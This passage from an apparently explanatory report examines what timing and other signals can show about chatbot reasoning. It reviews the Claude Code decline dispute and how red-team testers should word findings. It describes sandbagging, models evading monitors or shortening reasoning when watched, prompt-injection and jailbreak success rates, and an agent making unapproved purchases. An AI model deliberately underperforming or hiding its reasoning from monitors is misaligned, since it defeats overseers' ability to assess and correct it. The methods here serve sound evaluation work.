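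The report's central argument is that less reasoning caused the worse work. The lower effort setting and the turns with no reasoning in Cherny's five sessions fit that argument, but the bug doesn't. It removed reasoning that the model had already done, so the model could have generated as many new reasoning tokens as before and still seemed careless. Someone who judged effort by the quality of the work would have wrongly blamed reduced effort for the bug's effects. The instruction to write less can't have affected Vanik's figures, because the logs end two weeks before it took effect.

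### More sessions at the same time

Vanik changed how he worked during the same weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, encouraged by the results, he moved to five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some of these sessions started their own subagents, which made 26 per cent of the month's requests.

The expansion could have affected nearly every measure in the logs. New projects bring different tasks. If a subagent reads a file and the main session then edits it, a count limited to the main session's recent history will show an edit without a read. A person supervising ten sessions may also step in more abruptly than one following two. But the expansion can't explain the whole decline, because reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, when Vanik was still running only a few sessions.

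The report's cost comparison is affected more. It says requests rose 80-fold from February to March, and attributes a factor of 5 to 10 to extra sessions and most of the rest to wasted work. But it lists only 1,498 requests for February, alongside 5,608 user prompts. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February logs must be missing most of the requests, and the true increase was much smaller than 80-fold.

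### Did Anthropic ration reasoning at busy times?

Many users suspected that Claude thought less when Anthropic's servers were busy. Vanik's report tested this by sorting the thinking blocks by hour, in US Pacific time.

| | Working hours (9am to 5pm) | Evening and night (6pm to 5am) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 March | 553 characters | 607 characters |
| From 8 March | 589 characters | 485 characters |

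The later figures show more reasoning during the day than at night, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use reduced reasoning and working hours were the busiest. The report instead emphasizes the early evening, when many people in the US are online at home. It names 5pm as the worst hour, with a median of 423 characters, although its table has lower values at 7pm (373) and 9pm (411).

Its main argument for rationing is that the hourly medians differed more after 8 March. Before then, the longest was 2.6 times the shortest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times. But the 8.8 depends on the 1am median, which comes from only 13 thinking blocks. The next highest median, at 6am, comes from 50. Without these two hours, when Vanik's sessions did very little, the ratio is still about 2.6.

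Reasoning seemed longer at 10pm and 11pm, with medians of 759 and 988 characters from more than 500 blocks each. The cause may be lower server load or the kind of work Vanik gave his agents late at night. The logs don't include server load, and nobody ran the same task at different hours to separate the two explanations.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports speculation that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to save money or to free up computing power for Mythos, a more advanced model. Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default reasoning level, but denied any connection with Mythos or a shortage of computing power. In its April account, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

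A company's denial can't settle the question, but the hourly figures give little reason to doubt it. Anthropic did save tokens by lowering the default effort, which it says made users' allowances last longer. But that change applied to everyone on the default setting at every hour, which is different from cutting a user's reasoning when the servers are busy.

### What could a chat-only user have noticed?

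A user with only a chat window would have had no signatures, list of files read or record of individual turns, and would have had to rely mainly on waiting time. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, a guide for users of its apps, confirms that Claude responds sooner at lower effort.

The February fall was large enough that users could have detected it by timing responses. At 3.2 characters per token, the typical block shrank from about 690 tokens to 225. A service running at 80 tokens per second would take 8.6 seconds to generate the longer block and 2.8 seconds for the shorter one. Running the same question four to 13 times before the change, and as many times after it, would usually reveal a threefold difference, with more runs needed if the times varied more.

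These runs would have had to start before 9 February, though. A user who began timing in March, after noticing that something was wrong, would have had no earlier results to compare with. The effects of the March changes would also have been hard to separate. The lower effort setting shortened the wait, but hiding the reasoning did too, because the service no longer produced summaries. A tester who attributed the whole difference to fewer reasoning tokens would have overestimated the drop in reasoning.

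Users would have been wrong to infer from the missing text that Claude was reasoning less. Between 5 and 12 March, the reasoning disappeared from view, but the amount per block hardly changed.

A chat-only user could have found the other two faults more easily by reading the replies closely. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so asking the same thing in a resumed conversation and a fresh one would have exposed it. The instruction of 16 April made the answers visibly shorter. The user could not have told from either symptom how much the model was reasoning. A user with some developer access could also have sent the same tasks through the programming interface, which Anthropic says worked normally throughout. Better results there at the same effort level would have meant that the cause was in the product.

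Quick quality checks would probably have missed the lower effort setting. In Saxton's test of effort levels, the model could handle every task small enough to mark exactly, even at low effort. The users who noticed the decline in Claude Code were running long jobs on large codebases, where a skipped file or a forgotten decision causes trouble many steps later.

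## What can these signals support in a red-team report?

The programmers who measured Claude Code were right that it had got worse, but several of their explanations were wrong or impossible to check. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot could also explain a real result wrongly. The answer itself is a solid finding, but an explanation, such as that the model hardly thought about the question, needs separate evidence. That explanation is only worth investigating if the amount of reasoning affects how often the model fails.

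### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two of the company's first reasoning models while varying how much the models reasoned. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker could write anything. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. More reasoning usually made these attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

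The exceptions matter for red-team tests. The rules were less clear-cut when the attacker wanted help with something harmful. Attackers often found wording that didn't clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning did not reliably stop this.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in open models. They controlled the amount of reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of the rogue instructions planted in the text it was given when it had 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75 per cent when it had 16,000. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of harmful requests whatever its reasoning budget.

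Reasoning seems to matter more when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole request, and scattered them through long texts. They then asked a neutral question that the model could answer only by combining the fragments. The table shows how gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, did at each effort level with texts of about 16,000 tokens.

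| Effort | Average reasoning length | Safe replies | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

This is a very large effect, though about a quarter of the replies were still unsafe at high effort. Some replies labelled safe may also have been harmful, because Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the highest score for harm.

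Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical. They tested four open models, including gpt-oss-20b, and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning. The classifier predicted with 76 to 88 per cent accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. For 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the usual outcome was the same with or without reasoning. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds, and gpt-oss-20b became less willing.

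The classifier could succeed even if the reasoning affected the answers, because a model whose reasoning reliably reaches the same conclusion is also predictable. The comparison with reasoning switched off is better evidence that the reasoning had no effect on the answers. Its main measure was coarse and would count a prompt as unchanged even if its failure rate fell from 45 to 10 per cent. However, the finding that no model improved on both sides also held under looser criteria.

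The two studies probably got different results because they used different prompts. If the danger is plain in the question, a model may largely decide whether to refuse or comply before it writes any reasoning, but it may need the reasoning to notice a danger it has to piece together.

Longer reasoning can even be a weakness. Fortune (2025) described a study in which attackers hid a harmful request among harmless reasoning steps and succeeded more often as the reasoning got longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning makes models less accurate on some tasks, but it used newly designed tasks because standard arithmetic tests didn't show the effect. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that extra reasoning protects a model most if training has already made it fairly robust.

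### What providers report about effort and safety

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, seldom show how reasoning effort affects a particular failure. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because those settings account for most ChatGPT use, and ran the capability tests at the highest. A tester who gets a dangerous answer at High therefore has no published failure rate at that setting to compare it with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, is more helpful because it plots performance across effort levels.

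For Anthropic's models, the reported differences in prompt injection success between extended and standard thinking are small and vary in direction. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports how often single attempts to take over a model succeeded while it was operating a computer. With extended thinking, 12.0 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 14.4 per cent with standard thinking. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 0.43 and 0.39 per cent.

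VentureBeat reported similar figures for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. With Anthropic's safeguards on, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded when the model was thinking and none did when it wasn't. The test covered 129 environments. If each had the same number of attempts, one environment where attacks always succeeded would produce an overall success rate of 0.8 per cent, so a single vulnerable environment could explain the whole difference. Without the safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attacks succeeded with thinking on, so the safeguards mattered far more than whether the model was thinking.

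A tester shouldn't assume that reasoning effort makes the failure under investigation more or less likely. The best way to find out is to run the same prompt many times at two effort settings.

### "One prompt drew more reasoning than another"

This is the easiest claim to support with a stopwatch, using the paired tests described earlier. With a single pair, the difference has to be larger than any plausible change in speed could explain. Over many pairs, changes in speed tend to even out, so a smaller difference is enough.

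The main rival explanations for a difference between two prompts' results are a web search or a safety check that only one prompt triggers. Prompts can also change the amount of reasoning in ways the tester didn't intend. Zaremba and colleagues devised an attack that tries to make a model think less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in one evaluation, just telling the model about a monitor reading its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately. If only one prompt of a pair mentions a test, an audit or surveillance, that mention could explain the difference.

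With good evidence, a report on the medicines could say: "In 24 pairs of runs, the chatbot took a median of 2.7 times as long to begin its answer about the rare drugs as about the common ones, after subtracting the fixed delay. The most likely reason is that it generated more reasoning tokens." The report shouldn't say that the chatbot thought more carefully about the rare drugs, because more tokens don't guarantee more useful computation. If one prompt is dangerous and the other harmless, the report should also name a safety check as a possible cause of the difference.

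### "The service changed between two dates"

To support this claim, the tester needs results from before the suspected change, which the Claude Code users mostly lacked. The tests should use the same prompts, account, device and settings, and cover several days before the change and several days after it. With only one day of results from each period, the tester can't distinguish a lasting change from the effect of an unusually busy afternoon.

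A shorter wait at an unchanged speed suggests less reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the provider changed the model, the meaning of the effort level or the standing instructions. The provider's announcements may show which of these changed. For example, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an update to two of its models, on 7 October, 15 days after it had added the same models to an earlier report.

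A tester can mistake a difference between products for a change over time. In August 2026, people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations got a new version, while those using it in Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. A tester who moved from ordinary ChatGPT conversations to Codex would have compared two different models with the same name.

A shorter wait also doesn't mean that the service has become worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A report therefore needs timing data to show that the service changed, and marked answers to show that it got worse.

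A suitable wording is: "Between the first and last weeks of November, the median wait for this prompt fell from 28 to 11 seconds, while the speed on the reference prompt did not change. The service probably now does less reasoning on this prompt, but the cause is unknown."

### "The failure occurred with little reasoning"

A short wait can support this claim for a single answer. For example, the four-second answer about the medicines came too soon for the chatbot to have generated several thousand reasoning tokens at the speeds assumed earlier. The report should state the assumed top speed so readers can judge this limit.

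Readers will easily mistake "with little reasoning" for "because of little reasoning". For most prompts in Ri and colleagues' experiment, the most common outcome was the same whether or not the model reasoned. The chatbot may have learned something false about one of the drugs, and even long reasoning might not correct it.

In newer models, little written reasoning is also weaker evidence that the model did little work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. This is a problem for AI safety researchers too, because they rely on written reasoning to see what a model is doing.

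To test whether more reasoning would have helped, the tester can ask the question many times at the lowest and highest settings and compare the failure rates. The number of runs needed at each setting is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and the other numbers set the same error limits as in the timing tests. Detecting a fall from 60 to 30 per cent takes about 40 runs per setting. An effect as large as the one Fu and colleagues found between low and high effort would usually show up with about ten.

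A clear difference in results between effort levels shows an effect of the setting, which may not come from the reasoning itself. Fu and colleagues note that changing the effort level may also affect a model's style, its tendency to correct itself and how it applies its safety rules. They therefore treat effort as a way to diagnose failures rather than a defence against them. In ChatGPT, changing the level can also change the model, depending on the date and the plan.

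Suppose the chatbot calls the medicines safe in 14 of 20 runs at Instant and 5 of 20 at High. The report could then state: "The original answer began after four seconds, too soon for extensive reasoning unless the service was running unusually fast. In later tests, the same mistake was less common at the higher setting." If the tester hasn't run the comparison, only the first of those sentences is justified.

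### "The failure persists with much reasoning"

One dangerous answer at the High reasoning setting doesn't show that the model fails even when it reasons hard, because it may have skipped the reasoning. To support that claim, the tester needs repeated failures that each followed a long wait, with search and other tools switched off. A visible reasoning summary helps confirm that the model reasoned in those runs, although it doesn't show how much.

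Published results make such failures plausible. In Fu and colleagues' longest texts, gpt-oss-120b gave safe replies 12 per cent of the time at low effort and 63 per cent at high effort. A tester who saw only the failures at high effort might report that reasoning made no difference, even though the extra reasoning had prevented more than half of the failures seen at low effort. The report therefore needs the failure rate at high effort and, if it comments on the benefit of reasoning, the rate at low effort too.

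The number of attempts can greatly change how vulnerable a model appears. An earlier VentureBeat article about Claude Opus 4.6 reported a prompt injection test in which the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, but after 200 attempts the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. Some cases must have been much harder to break than others, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of the 200 would almost always succeed.

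If 9 of 30 runs fail after long waits, the tester can write: "At High, with a median wait of 45 seconds, the chatbot made this mistake in 9 of 30 runs. Long reasoning did not reliably prevent it." The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 15 to 49 per cent, so the report shouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure of 30 per cent. The second sentence of the quoted statement assumes that the model spent most of the wait reasoning, which the tester should support with runs of the reference prompt. To claim that the reasoning caused the mistake, the tester would need to find a lower failure rate at low effort, and even then the effort setting could have affected the failure rate in some other way.

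### "The model underperformed on purpose"

AI safety researchers worry that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Sandbagging is the most serious of the five claims, but a chat window provides less evidence for it than for the other four.

The claim that a model failed deliberately has two parts: it could have done better, and it did worse in order to achieve something. Testers can sometimes establish the first part by showing that the same model solves equivalent questions in another setting. Waiting times don't reveal why it did worse. A model that works out the right answer and then disguises it might need a long time, while one with a simple tendency to fail certain questions might need no extra time. Honest mistakes can also be quick or slow. Since any wait is compatible with either deliberate failure or an honest mistake,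 and nobody knows how long deliberate failures usually take, the wait gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

Repeated answers are also ambiguous evidence. Five identical wrong answers could come from a policy of failing, a false belief or a stock phrase. If the answers vary, the model might be deliberately failing at random or guessing.

Even companies with full access find it difficult to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with one monitoring system that saw only the model's reasoning, one that saw only its actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. The company says that someone with access only to the actions would find this hard, and a chat user is in roughly that position. Seeing the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either, because when OpenAI prompted GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without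 alerting monitors built to catch this. That experiment doesn't show that the model does this unprompted.

Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and had a model grade them for signs of sandbagging or refusal, according to its account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. thezvi objects that this relies on the model admitting in its visible thinking that it is hiding something. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to hide something regularly without ever mentioning it. A tester with only a chat window can't carry out this check.

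There are also many ordinary reasons for a model to do worse than it could. It may have used too little reasoning, followed an instruction to be brief, or avoided a topic because of its safety training. The service may have switched to a weaker model. The attack can also reduce performance. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how Claude models performed under prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost only 7.7 per cent. The losses were largest on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. If a tester gets a weak answer after such a prompt, the prompt may have caused it.

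Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes deliberate underperformance a practical concern. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest effort level and 50.6 per cent at the highest. This increase could be partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention it. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing. Raising the effort may change how a model understands the test as well as how long it thinks.

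A tester can look for signs of deliberate underperformance by changing only the stated consequences of success. For example, half of the runs could say that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model, while the other half include a neutral sentence of the same length. If scores fall only in the first group, the report can state: "The model scored lower when the prompt said that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is consistent with deliberate underperformance, but the sentence may have affected the answers in other ways." Without such an experiment, the report can justifiably say only that the model performed worse in one setting than in another. Waiting times shouldn't be used as evidence for either conclusion.

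### Combining the signals

Several weak signals can add up to a strong case, but only if each one contributes something new. A likelihood ratio measures how much: it is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The calculation then works with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether a chatbot reasoned a lot or a little before answering. In trial runs, 60 per cent of answers with a lot of reasoning began after more than 25 seconds, compared with 15 per cent of answers with a little. The test answer began after 30 seconds. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, meaning a wait of more than 25 seconds is four times as likely with a lot of reasoning as with a little. If the tester considered the two equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 that the chatbot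 reasoned a lot, a probability of 80 per cent.

The on-screen timer reads "Thought for 28 seconds". By itself, this would also favour much reasoning by about 4 to 1. But the timer covers almost the same interval as the stopwatch, so multiplying the two ratios to get 16 to 1 would count nearly the same evidence twice. The tester needs the probability of that timer reading *given that the wait was 30 seconds*. This might be 95 per cent if the model reasoned a lot and 93 per cent if it reasoned little but something else caused the wait, which makes the ratio 1.02.

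The chatbot also gives the same answer in five out of five fresh conversations. Such agreement might occur 60 per cent of the time when the chatbot reasons a lot and 50 per cent of the time when it reasons little, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of much reasoning so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | | 50% |
| Wait of 30 seconds | 4 | 80% |
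| Timer shows 28 seconds | 1.02 | 80% |
| Five matching answers | 1.2 | 83% |

Counting the timer as a second independent signal would have raised the result to 95 per cent, greatly overstating the case. The small contribution from the matching answers is also doubtful. Hägele and colleagues found that longer runs at the same setting tended to agree less, so the ratio could just as well be 0.8, which would make the final probability 77 per cent. A tester who doesn't know whether a signal raises or lowers the probability should leave it out.

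The final probability also depends on the starting odds. If the chatbot usually reasons hard about only one in five questions of this type, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the three signals together raise the probability of hard reasoning to only about 55 per cent. If the report gives the likelihood ratio alongside the final probability, readers can apply their own starting odds.

The ratio of 4 also depends on what the trial runs included. Suppose search was switched off in the trial runs, but one answer in five in the real test involves an undetected web search. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those answers begin after more than 25 seconds. The probability of a long wait then rises to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66 with much reasoning and to 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.30 with little, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2.2.

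These probabilities are hard for chat users to obtain because the chat window doesn't show which trial answers followed much reasoning. Users can time similar questions at the lowest and highest settings, which gives the likelihood ratio for *requested* effort, or they can collect token counts through the programming interface, though the chat service may behave differently. Either way, the ratios will be rough. The calculation is still useful because the tester has to state how much weight each signal carries and avoids counting the same evidence twice.

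### What to record

Other people can check a finding only if they know how the tester obtained it. A useful report includes:

- the date, time and time zone of each run;
- the product, such as ChatGPT or ChatGPT Work, the app or website, and the device;
- the subscription plan, since it affects which models and effort levels are available;
- the model and effort labels exactly as they appeared, with any notice of a switch;
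- whether memory, web search, custom instructions and other tools were on;
- the full text of every prompt, including the reference prompt;
- the raw time for each run, and for the reference runs around it, before any averaging or conversion into tokens;
- the number of runs planned and completed for each prompt;
- every answer, including harmless ones and refusals;
- every timeout, error and excluded run, with the reason and whether the rule existed before the test.

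The complete set of answers matters because a screenshot of the worst one doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such an answer. If some answers contain dangerous instructions, the tester can publish the categories of those answers and give the full text only to the provider or a trusted reviewer.

Effort labels are easy to get wrong, even for the company that makes the model. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one test from "max" to "high". Readers who relied on the first version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the highest setting helped. Screenshots of the settings for each batch of runs make such errors easier to find.

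### When to ask for token counts

A tester should look for an actual token count if the conclusion depends on whether the model generated no reasoning tokens or a few hundred, if the finding concerns one particular answer, or if it accuses a company of secretly reducing its model's reasoning. Timing is too uncertain to support the first two on its own, and the third is too serious an accusation to rest on an estimate alone.

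Only the provider can recover the count for a past answer. The tester should save the conversation and note any identifier the product displays, so that the provider can find the request in its records. In the Claude Code dispute, session identifiers let Anthropic confirm that the model had skipped reasoning on certain turns, which nobody outside the company could have proved. The provider may refuse or not reply, and any answer it gives will be hard to verify, but a specific request is easier to answer than a general complaint.

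The API gives token counts only for new answers. Rerunning the prompt through it can show how waiting time relates to token use in that model, and whether the model *can* make the mistake without reasoning. It can't show how many tokens came before the original answer, because the number varies from run to run and the chatbot and API may differ in other ways.

The instructions are one such difference. OpenAI's own apps include a standard developer prompt meant to discourage the model from misleading users, but OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour without that prompt. An outside developer's requests might lack it too. Such instructions can have large effects. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on realistic office work with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation. The model caused an unwanted outcome, such as a purchase nobody had approved, in 18.8 per cent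 of cases without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. Users get the policy by default, but developers can supply their own version, so two products built on the same model can have quite different failure rates.

A rerun may also produce an answer that the chat product would have blocked, because the safeguards can differ. OpenAI usually tests its models' safety without the filters that its products use. For GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, it adds a separate measure to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users, and applies further restrictions if it believes that a user is under 18.

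A rerun without the failure doesn't refute the original finding. Even if the two services are identical, ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. If the failure recurs through the programming interface with a reported count of zero reasoning tokens, the tester can state that the model makes this mistake there without written reasoning. For the chat product, the report should still describe the original answer, its four-second wait and how much reasoning that wait allows.
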